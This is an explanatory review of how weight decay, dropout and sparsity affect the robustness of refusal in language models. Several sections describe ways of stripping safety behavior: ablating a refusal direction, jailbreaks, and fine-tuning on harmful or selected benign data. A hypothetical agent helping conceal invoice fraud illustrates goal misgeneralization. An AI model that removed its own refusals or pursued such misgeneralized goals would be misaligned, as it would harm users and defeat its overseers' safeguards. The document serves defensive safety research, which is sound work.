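# How weight decay, dropout and sparsity affect the robustness of safety behavior in language models

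## What the regularizers do and how safety behavior is tested

Regularization limits which solutions a neural network can settle on, usually to reduce overfitting, in which the network closely matches its training data but performs poorly on other data. Weight decay, dropout and sparsity are three common forms. Weight decay shrinks all the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) slightly toward zero at each training step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Sparsity is the share of weights or parts that are zero or inactive, and engineers raise it either by removing weights or parts from a finished network or by building the network sparse from the start.

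Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests and act on stated values, but it can also overfit. A model may refuse a plain request for bomb instructions and then comply when the same request is placed inside a short story or written in a language the safety data barely covered. The question is whether ordinary regularizers also make refusal and other behavior consistent with those values more robust to adversarial prompts and unfamiliar situations.

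Weight decay and dropout don necessarily make a model learn the refusal rule that safety training intends. Suppose a safety dataset pairs a few thousand harmful requests, all of them short, direct questions, with refusals. At least two rules fit that data perfectly. One is to refuse whatever would help somebody do serious harm. The other is to refuse short, direct questions that contain words like "bomb" or "malware". Weight decay favors small weights, but there is no general reason why the rule about harm should need smaller weights than the rule about words, and it could easily need larger ones. Dropout keeps the network from relying on a single cue, which might push it toward the rule about harm or might just make it rely on several superficial cues instead of one.

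This kind of preference is called inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training produces one or the other depending on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights. A regularizer changes the inductive bias, but only experiments can show whether the change favors the rule about harm or the word list.

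### Weight decay

Training moves the weights in many small steps. At each step an optimizer computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error on the current batch of text, and shifts the weights a little that way. Many language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that adds a separate decay step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the two parts as follows:

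θ′ = θₜ − γ · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ − γ · λ · θₜ

Here θₜ is the weight before the step, γ is the learning rate (the step size), m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability, and λ is the weight decay. Each step applies the gradient update and also subtracts γλ times the old weight. Without any gradient, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − γλ. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) uses the same factor and attributes the convention to PyTorch, a widely used software library.

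That factor is 0.99994 with a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay of 0.1. Over 50,000 steps at that learning rate, a weight that no gradient supports would shrink to about 5% of its starting size. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. With the same decay, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002 would shrink an unsupported weight by only about 0.2%. The effect of a decay setting therefore can't be judged without the learning rate and the number of steps.

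Two experiments that both report "weight decay" may have constrained different weights, because the term covers two methods. Older software often implemented weight decay as an L2 penalty, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that is added to the training loss. Decoupled weight decay instead shrinks the weights in a separate step, all at the same relative rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, after a rescaling by the learning rate, but not under Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides the penalty too, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. On image classification, switching to decoupled decay reduced test error by 15% in relative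 terms.

The effect of weight decay depends heavily on how often the training data repeats. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has traditionally gone through its text collection about once (a single epoch), which leaves little room for overfitting. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters in this way, with decay at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The gap between training and test performance was close to zero even without decay, so there was little overfitting to reduce, but decay did lower the final training loss. They propose that smaller weights give each update a larger effect, since a step of fixed size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. To check this, they trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate at each step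 to match that effect, and its whole loss curve matched the one produced with decay.

The match held only in full 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the less precise 16-bit format standard for large-scale training, runs at a learning rate of 0.001 diverged for every random seed without weight decay, and adding it prevented the divergence. So in single-epoch pretraining, weight decay mostly helps optimization and stability. The abstract calls weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer", while the conclusion uses "seldom", which is probably more accurate for a result from one small language model.

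Single-epoch pretraining is becoming less common because fresh human-written text is running out. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, describe training on repeated data as standard practice by now. In their experiments on repeated data, weight decay values from 0.05 to 0.4 made no difference beyond noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), however, reports a best weight decay of 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 epochs, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion parameters trained for 8. Those values are 16 and 32 times the usual 0.1. The two results need not conflict, because Jha and colleagues may have stopped their sweep at too low a value.

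Safety training falls between these cases. It uses small datasets, often for several passes, so overfitting is a risk. But its runs are short, so by the arithmetic above, a weight decay of 0.1 barely shrinks the weights.

### Dropout

During training, dropout multiplies each unit's output h by a random mask m and rescales whatever survives:

h̃ = m · h / (1 − p), where m is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p

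According to its documentation, PyTorch's *Dropout* sets each output to zero with probability p during training and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), drawing a fresh mask on every pass through the network. With p = 0.2, a fifth of the outputs become zero on average and the rest grow by a factor of 1.25, so the expected output stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). After training, dropout is turned off. The original paper, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), rescales at test time instead. It also uses p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, so a p of 0.9 in that paper corresponds to 0.1 in current software.

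Srivastava and colleagues were concerned about co-adaptation, in which units come to work only in combination with particular other units. They compared it to a conspiracy that needs fifty people to play their parts. Such a plot can succeed if conditions never change, but ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc when conditions do change. A network of n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, and dropout trains a random one each time, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Reducing co-adaptation is appealing for safety because, if refusal depends on one fragile combination of units, a prompt that disturbs any of them could switch it off.

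There is some evidence that dropout spreads functions across the network in language models too, but this evidence concerns text prediction, not safety. Jha and colleagues removed single components from networks made of many parallel sub-networks and measured how much prediction worsened. The typical damage was smaller in models trained with dropout.

Despite this, dropout has largely disappeared from pretraining. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to LLaMA, whose developers report no dropout. They also pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) for a single epoch at dropout rates of up to 0.3, and tried a variant with dropout only in the first 35% of training. Models trained without any dropout had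 lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better on a test of logical inference. Current small-scale recipes also omit dropout. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), for example, uses none, with a weight decay of 0.1.

The effect of dropout also depends on how much the data repeats. Jha and colleagues found that strong dropout hurt when the data repeated little but sharply reduced overfitting when it repeated a lot. Liu and colleagues switched dropout back on for fine-tuning, where the model goes over a small dataset more than once. Safety training is therefore a more natural place than pretraining to look for an effect of dropout on refusal.

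Liu and colleagues also tried to overwrite individual facts in the BERT models. With MEND, a method that edits weights using gradients, the edits succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit misses some of them. This explanation is uncertain, because Srivastava and colleagues had argued that merely making copies would be a poor way for a network to cope with dropout. If refusal behaved like a fact in this respect, dropout might make it harder to remove. But dropout made no significant difference with ReFT, a method that edits the model's internal representations instead, so any protection would depend on which method an attacker used.

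### Sparsity

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) classifies sparsity by where the zeros fall. In unstructured sparsity, they can fall anywhere in a weight matrix. Structured sparsity removes whole neurons, filters or layers, leaving a smaller ordinary network. Semi-structured sparsity lies between the two. In the common 2:4 pattern, every group of four weights contains exactly two nonzero ones, and suitable hardware can use this regularity to run faster.

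These patterns usually come from pruning, which zeroes or removes chosen weights, neurons or layers of a trained network. Pruning methods use a score to rank what can be removed. Wanda, for example, multiplies a weight's size by the size of the inputs that reach it. Unstructured pruning can remove more than structured pruning before accuracy drops because it can select weights individually. Weights that matter little for accuracy may still matter for refusal, but the score doesn't measure this unless harmful prompts are among the inputs used to compute it.

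Other networks are sparse by design. Training a weight-sparse transformer (transformers are the standard architecture of language models) forces most of its weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes how the few remaining nonzero weights form circuits, small sub-networks that carry out one task, while the model keeps some of its language ability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable pretraining loss. A refusal circuit this compact would be easier to inspect, but presumably also easier to remove.

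The most widespread form of built-in sparsity is the mixture-of-experts model. It replaces a block in each layer with many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of them. Most of the model is idle for any given token, but no weight has to be zero. A mixture-of-experts model has more parameters in total than a dense model that uses the same number per token, so it can overfit more. Jha and colleagues found that dense models began to degrade when the data was repeated 8 times and mixture-of-experts models when it was repeated 4 times. By 32 repetitions, the dense models performed better. A finding about pruned models, which have lost capacity, is therefore weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models.

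### From pretraining to refusal

A freshly pretrained model continues harmful text as readily as any other text. Developers then add a post-training phase, usually a mix of fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores given to its own answers. Safety training is the part of this phase that teaches refusal, which means declining a request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks use role-play or translation, and others append a string of odd characters found by automated search.

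Many experiments on refusal use LoRA adapters because they reduce the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of nearly 17 million. Weight decay on B and A shrinks the correction and so moves the model back toward its starting point, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls the weights themselves toward zero.

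Researchers can also study refusal through a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token in a prompt. Subtracting the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones gives a refusal direction r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scaled r to length 1 and removed it from each activation x by computing x − (x · r)r. Doing this at every layer and token largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

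A single direction does not fully account for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions. Removing the safety direction collapsed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were unanswerable for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), also found one direction for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for whether to refuse. Under a successful jailbreak, the model may still represent the request as harmful but answer it anyway, and a regularizer that improved the recognition of harm would not prevent this.

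### Counting refusals

Three rates recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, usually jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond without refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful.

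Suppose a tester gives 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless prompts to each of three models. One is an ordinary chat model, one refuses everything, and one has had so many weights pruned that it produces gibberish.

| | Ordinary model | Refuses everything | Produces gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate | 6% | 100% | 0% |
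| Harmless prompts with a useful answer | 94% | 0% | 0% |

If attack success is the only measure, a model that refuses everything and a model too broken to give useful answers both look perfectly robust. Testing for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, identifies the first model, but identifying the second requires a measure of ordinary usefulness. Pruning and heavy dropout can damage a model's general abilities, so a study of either could mistake a broken model for a robust one. When Joad and colleagues amplified refusal directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, whichever direction they used.

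The choice of prompts matters just as much. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 200 prompts, half of which the unmodified model had handled wrongly, so its refusal rate and over-refusal rate were both 50% by construction. This design makes changes in either direction easy to detect, but the 50% isn't comparable with a rate from an ordinary benchmark. A person or, more often, another model also has to classify each response as a refusal or not. Joad and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard and checked it against human judgments.

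### Four different tests

Studies describe models as "robust" or "safe" on the strength of four kinds of test that measure different things.

The simplest test uses undisguised harmful prompts. It shows whether safety training worked at all, though the word-list rule from the opening example would also pass it. The test is poorly suited to detecting an effect of regularization, because modern chat models already refuse nearly all such prompts and have little room to improve.

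Jailbreaks keep the harmful request but change its form, so they can help show whether a model has learned to refuse certain words or to refuse harmful requests. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks measures resistance only to those prompts, some of which may resemble the safety training data. An attack optimized against the model under test is a much harder test. If a regularizer lowers attack success only on the fixed collection, it may have just changed which prompts succeed.

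Later fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt. An attacker with access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service can train the model on harmful answers, and a well-meaning customer can weaken refusal by accident while training it on, say, medical questions. The tester then gives the model harmful prompts and measures again how often it refuses. Removing the refusal direction belongs with this test because it also changes the model's internals. Resistance to jailbreaks does not imply resistance to these changes, so a model that refuses every known jailbreak might stop refusing harmful requests after a few hundred training steps.

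The fourth test checks whether a model acts on its stated values in situations unlike any in its safety training. These situations may involve no attacker and no obviously harmful request. For example, an AI agent sorting invoices might find signs of fraud, and refusing to continue might be the wrong response. Refusal rates are of little help here, so the tester has to judge whether the model's actions fit its stated values.

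This last test can reveal goal misgeneralization, in which a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the model must still have the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior must fit some other goal. Most of their evidence comes from experiments with game-playing agents, but their examples include a language model, InstructGPT, which was intended to be helpful, truthful and harmless but behaved as if its goal were to be informative even when that was harmful. If a heavily pruned model rambles when given the fraudulent invoices, it has lost the ability to achieve the intended goal, so that is a failure of capability. If it works out what the fraud is and helps to conceal it because the user seemed to want the books to balance, that is goal misgeneralization, which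 an attack success rate would not have detected.

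## Weight decay during pretraining

The most direct evidence on weight decay and safety comes from Han and colleagues, who varied weight decay during pretraining and then gave the models the same further training. They mainly studied plasticity, or how well a trained model learns from further training. They measured it by fine-tuning each model on a task and testing it on that task. Eleven of the twelve tasks involved reasoning or language understanding, and one was safety.

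### Better after fine-tuning, but not always before

The experiment covered Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion. Han and colleagues trained most of them on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers usually use far more tokens, so they also trained some OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter, or 210 billion tokens. The models within each group differed only in weight decay.

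| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay values tried | Decay with lowest pretraining loss | Decay with best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | eleven, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

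In every group, the pretraining weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the usual 0.1. The most surprising result came from the long OLMo-2 runs, where the base model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The loss was 2.6088 with a decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0, but the models with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Only four values were tried, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0.

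The base models' accuracy before fine-tuning did little to predict this. At 20 tokens per parameter, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 improved average accuracy on five language benchmarks by about one percentage point. At 140 tokens per parameter, accuracy was 61% with a decay of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Han and colleagues conclude that decay doesn't seem to affect performance before fine-tuning, which is fair for 0.3 but not for 1.0.

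They also checked whether the advantage depended on other training settings. They pretrained OLMo-2 models at three learning rates and, separately, fine-tuned models 216 times with different combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning decay. The advantage of higher pretraining decay held throughout. These checks used only reasoning datasets, so they don't show whether the safety result is equally stable.

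### The safety test

For the safety task, Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up between 1.5% and 9% of the mixture. They trained for three passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 1,000 steps. The models then answered 100 harmful prompts, and a separate scoring model rated each answer from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The data, the prompts and the scoring model came from earlier work on safety tuning by Bianchi and colleagues.

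Higher pretraining decay reportedly helped here too. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the evidence for better plasticity as consistent across all settings, including the safety task. The original paper plots the harmfulness scores for each of the five groups, but its text doesn't give the size of the effect. Its general claim also covers only models with a reasonable pretraining loss. Very high decay, such as 10, could badly damage pretraining, so the result doesn't mean that more decay always makes a model safer. The 4-billion-parameter model has results for only three decay values, which could hardly reveal a more complicated pattern.

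Plain harmful prompts are more informative for these small models than for a finished chat model, because the small models had only just begun to learn refusal and could still improve. But the prompts included no jailbreaks, so the result can't show whether weight decay makes a model more likely to learn a general rule about harm than a list of words.

The test also did not measure over-refusal or usefulness, so a model that refused everything or wrote nonsense could have received a low harmfulness score. Nonsense is an unlikely explanation at moderate decay, because the same base models improved on the other eleven tasks. Excessive refusal is harder to rule out, because a model that learns more from 2,000 refusals might also refuse harmless requests. Checking this requires testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

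### Why higher decay might help

Han and colleagues looked inside the pretrained models for changes that could explain the gain, and found that higher decay makes some information easier to read from a model's activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate activations with flat boundaries, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews and to sort news articles into four topics. Probes generally did better on models with higher decay, at every layer and in all five groups, though a small increase in decay sometimes left accuracy unchanged or slightly lowered it. Models with higher probe accuracy also tended to do better after fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning works better when it can reuse distinctions the model already represents clearly.

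The probes tested sentiment and topic, not harm, so applying their results to refusal is an inference. The results might carry over because a refusal direction is also a linear separation, in this case between harmful and harmless prompts. If weight decay made that separation cleaner, safety training might need fewer examples, but an attacker might also find the direction easier to locate and remove.

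Decay also simplified the attention matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. A transformer computes these strengths using the query-key matrix W = W_Kᵀ W_Q, a product of two smaller matrices. An L2 penalty on the two factors tends to reduce the rank of W, which is loosely the number of independent comparisons it makes between tokens. A component of W with size s requires a part of size √s in each factor, so half the sum of their squares is (s + s)/2 = s. The penalty on W is therefore the sum of its component sizes rather than the sum of their squares. It shrinks weak components just as hard as strong ones, so weak components can disappear entirely.

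That argument concerns an L2 penalty, but AdamW applies decay separately, so the measurements matter more here than the theory. Han and colleagues counted how many of a matrix's largest components were needed to reach 95% of its total strength. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved this count for the query-key matrix, while the usual 0.1 left the matrix close to full rank. The matrix that determines what information attention passes on barely changed at 1.0. In the Llama-2 models, its rank collapsed only at higher decay values, and performance collapsed with it. Han and colleagues conjecture that a simpler query-key matrix fits less of the noise in the pretraining text and so captures patterns that are useful elsewhere.

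The remaining explanation is reduced overfitting. Han and colleagues measured the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data for the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased, so the models with higher decay were less closely fitted to their training data.

Han and colleagues changed only the decay within each group, so their experiment can show that decay caused the difference in plasticity. But decay changed the probes, the attention matrices, the overfitting and the fine-tuned performance all at once, so the experiment can't show which change inside the models was responsible. Han and colleagues offer these changes only as potential explanations. To show that lower rank improves plasticity, for example, someone would have to lower the rank without changing the decay and see whether fine-tuning still improved.

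A simpler possibility is that higher decay leaves smaller weights, so a fixed fine-tuning learning rate changes them more in relative terms. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, show how much this can matter for the embedding table, which represents each token as a list of numbers. OLMo 2 exempts this table from decay, so its weights keep growing during pretraining. When Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the table and trained a new one at a fixed learning rate, later versions of the model learned more slowly, which looks like a loss of plasticity. Much of the lag came from the learning rate being too small for the larger weights in the table. In small networks built like OLMo 2, this mismatch raised the loss by 0.228 nats (a unit of loss) when the table was exempt from decay, but by only 0.017 when decay applied to it as well. However, decaying the table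 raised pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

Once Nakatsuka and Kubo matched the relative learning rate and gave the new table the same statistics as the old one, later versions of OLMo 2 learned faster than an early version. When each version used its own best learning rate, they learned equally fast. Later versions had seemed less able to learn largely because the learning rate and starting point were badly chosen.

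The same thing probably explains at most part of the results of Han and colleagues, since higher pretraining decay still led to better mathematical reasoning when each model used its best fine-tuning settings. The safety test, however, used one learning rate for all models of up to about 1 billion parameters and one for the 4-billion-parameter models. The models with low decay might have learned refusal just as well at a higher rate. Repeating the safety test at several learning rates would be an easy way to check.

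### What decay makes a model forget

A model that overfits less should retain less of its individual training examples. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this by inserting benchmark questions, some of them 144 times, into the pretraining data of a model with 124 million parameters, then continuing to train it on other text. At first the model did far better on those questions than on similar ones it had never seen. After enough new text, this advantage disappeared.

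They then repeated the continuation with four decay values, keeping everything else constant. Higher decay caused faster forgetting. With a decay of 0.1 the process played out over tens of thousands of steps, and with the strongest decay it took around a hundred. The reason becomes clear from unrolling the AdamW update over a whole run of T steps:

θ_T = W(0) · θ₀ − Σₜ W(t) · γₜ · ĝₜ

W(t) = (1 − γₜ₊₁λ)(1 − γₜ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − γ_Tλ)

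Here ĝₜ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling, and W(t) is the share of the update from step t that is still directly present in the final weights. Higher decay makes this share shrink faster. In Han and colleagues' shorter OLMo-2 runs (about 14,000 steps), an update from the start would keep roughly 73% of its size with a decay of 0.1 but only 4% with 1.0. In the longer runs (about 100,000 steps), a decay of 0.1 would reduce it to 2 or 3%. This may partly explain why the best decay was lower for the longer runs.

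Forgetting was faster than this formula predicts, and it also happened without weight decay, because later updates can overwrite earlier ones. But when Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh text, the model never completely forgot the inserted questions. They caution that their results cover only benchmark questions, and that models might forget random strings or personal information differently.

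Frequent repetition can counteract decay. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorized text through the pretraining of the Pythia models. For passages that appeared very often, the decay updates tended to work against memorization, which suggests that repetition preserved them. Higher decay might therefore remove a rare dangerous recipe from a model's memory, but a recipe copied across hundreds of websites would probably survive. Neither experiment tested dangerous text, so this too is an inference.

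Forgetting during pretraining could matter when developers put safety examples into the pretraining data, but it can't erase refusals that a model learns only afterwards. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was pretrained on such data, with refusal training throughout. Its model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.0005 and 600 billion tokens, or about 286,000 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, about a quarter of the earliest update would remain at the end, compared with less than a millionth at a decay of 0.1. This doesn't show that low decay made SafeLM safer, because the model card gives only one decay value and the model had many chances to relearn anything it lost from later safety examples.

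The effect of weight decay can also depend on when it is applied. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes runs with the Muon optimizer that used decay only early in training. Compared with a run without decay, one such run had a loss 0.024 nats higher at step 8,000 but 0.037 nats lower at step 14,400, so stopping the comparison at step 8,000 would have led to the opposite conclusion. Decay added only during fine-tuning may do much less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it had a minimal and noisy effect on loss.

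### Whether safety would also be easier to lose

If higher decay helps a model learn refusal, it might also make refusal easier to unlearn. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, as *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes. Researchers call the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a model has to keep what it knows (stability) while learning new things (plasticity).

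Plasticity loss is a decline in a model's ability to learn new things, as distinct from forgetting what it has already learned. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in repeated cycles and tested after each cycle how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became worse at learning it, though the decline came later in the larger ones. They all used the default weight decay of 0.1, which evidently doesn't prevent plasticity loss, but the experiment can't show whether a higher value would.

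Han and colleagues examined the trade-off, though not for safety. They measured stability by how much a model's accuracy on the five language benchmarks changed when they fine-tuned it on reasoning. The more plastic models tended to have higher benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning, even though some of them had lost more of their original accuracy.

The same could be true of refusal. Suppose that, after identical safety training, a model with high pretraining decay refuses 95% of harmful prompts and one with low decay refuses 85%. If later training on medical questions lowers these rates by 15 and 10 percentage points, the first model has lost more but still refuses more often, 80% against 75%. If the first model lost more than 20 points and the second still lost 10, the first would refuse less often. These numbers are invented, and we can't tell from Han and colleagues' results which case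 is more likely, because they never fine-tuned the models again after safety training. A useful experiment would be to adjust the safety training until both models refuse equally often, then fine-tune them on the same new data and compare how many refusals each loses.

One reason for optimism is that learning and forgetting don't have to rise together. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the harm that fine-tuning does to earlier abilities as

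increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises in that direction. A plastic model might move further and forget more. But if the curvature is low enough, it can move a long way with little damage.

Watts and colleagues reduced curvature with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed. Unlike Han and colleagues in their stability comparison, they compared models that had learned the new task equally well. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with the method and 0.5 without it. Applying the method late in the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but didn't help after fine-tuning on music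 data. Weight decay might lower curvature too, or it might only make the weights move further. Watts and colleagues didn't vary weight decay, and they measured how much the models forgot of their general language abilities, not of their refusals.

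## Weight decay and penalties on change during fine-tuning

Weight decay during pretraining can noticeably change how well a model learns later. During fine-tuning its effect is much weaker, and in ordinary full fine-tuning it doesn't pull the model toward safe behavior. Penalties that keep a model close to its safety-trained version work considerably better, though some also stop the model from learning its new task.

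### What decay pulls toward

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Write θ_safe for a weight's value after safety training and Δ for the change that fine-tuning has made to it so far. Each step of weight decay then subtracts

γλ · (θ_safe + Δ)

so it shrinks the safety-trained value along with the change. Followed to its end, this pull leads to a network whose weights are all zero, which wouldn't refuse anything.

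Weight decay pulls the model in a more useful direction when fine-tuning uses a LoRA adapter. It shrinks only the adapter's two matrices, so decaying them all the way to zero would remove the adapter's change to the weights and restore the safety-trained model.

In practice, neither pull moves the weights much. Over 1,000 steps with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight shrinks by about 0.1% if no gradient counteracts the decay. At 0.0002, a fairly high learning rate that people use with LoRA, it shrinks by about 2%. The LoRA correction would shrink by about 4%, because it is the product of two factors that each shrink by about 2%. These figures assume a constant learning rate. Most schedules lower the rate during training, which roughly halves the effect.

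Fine-tuning can remove refusal well before weight decay has noticeably changed the weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Over those steps, a weight decay of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by about 0.001%.

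Safety studies usually use a single value for weight decay and a single value for dropout. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for both. With its learning-rate schedule, decay would have shrunk an unsupported LoRA correction by roughly 1.5% over 3,000 steps. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) used a decay of 0.01 and no dropout, and its main runs lasted only about 340 steps. Sweeps of either setting during this kind of fine-tuning are hard to find. A decay far above 0.1 might help a LoRA model keep its refusals, but that is a guess.

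The learning rate matters more. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes fine-tuning on harmless examples selected because they do unusual damage to safety. Harmfulness increased at learning rates above 0.00005 until it plateaued, and it tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. A lower learning rate is therefore a simple precaution, although a fair comparison would also check that the model still learns its task.

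### Pulling toward the safety-trained model

Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of refusal as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They tried six remedies from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math problems, the sentiment of film reviews, or code. The table gives attack success rates on plain harmful prompts, with accuracy on the new task in brackets.

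| Method | Math | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8%) | 6.2% (95.4%) | 46.4% (20.7%) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8%) | 1.6% (92.2%) | 8.7% (8.5%) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4%) | 2.1% (94.5%) | 4.3% (18.9%) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8%) | 2.2% (90.4%) | 9.3% (14.6%) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6%) | 1.6% (95.4%) | 0.4% (20.7%) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0%) | 0.7% (94.4%) | 0.5% (18.9%) |
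| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0%) | 0.2% (87.3%) | 0.0% (20.1%) |

The closest relative of weight decay here is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds this penalty to the training loss:

Σᵢ (λ_EWC / 2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls each weight toward its safety-trained value. The strength of the pull depends on the weight's Fisher information, Fᵢ, which estimates how sensitive the model's safety behavior is to that weight. This should hold the weights that matter for refusal in place and leave the others free to learn the new task. But attack success was still 44.8% after training on math, and accuracy on code fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. EWC seems to have constrained the model too little in the first case and too much in the second.

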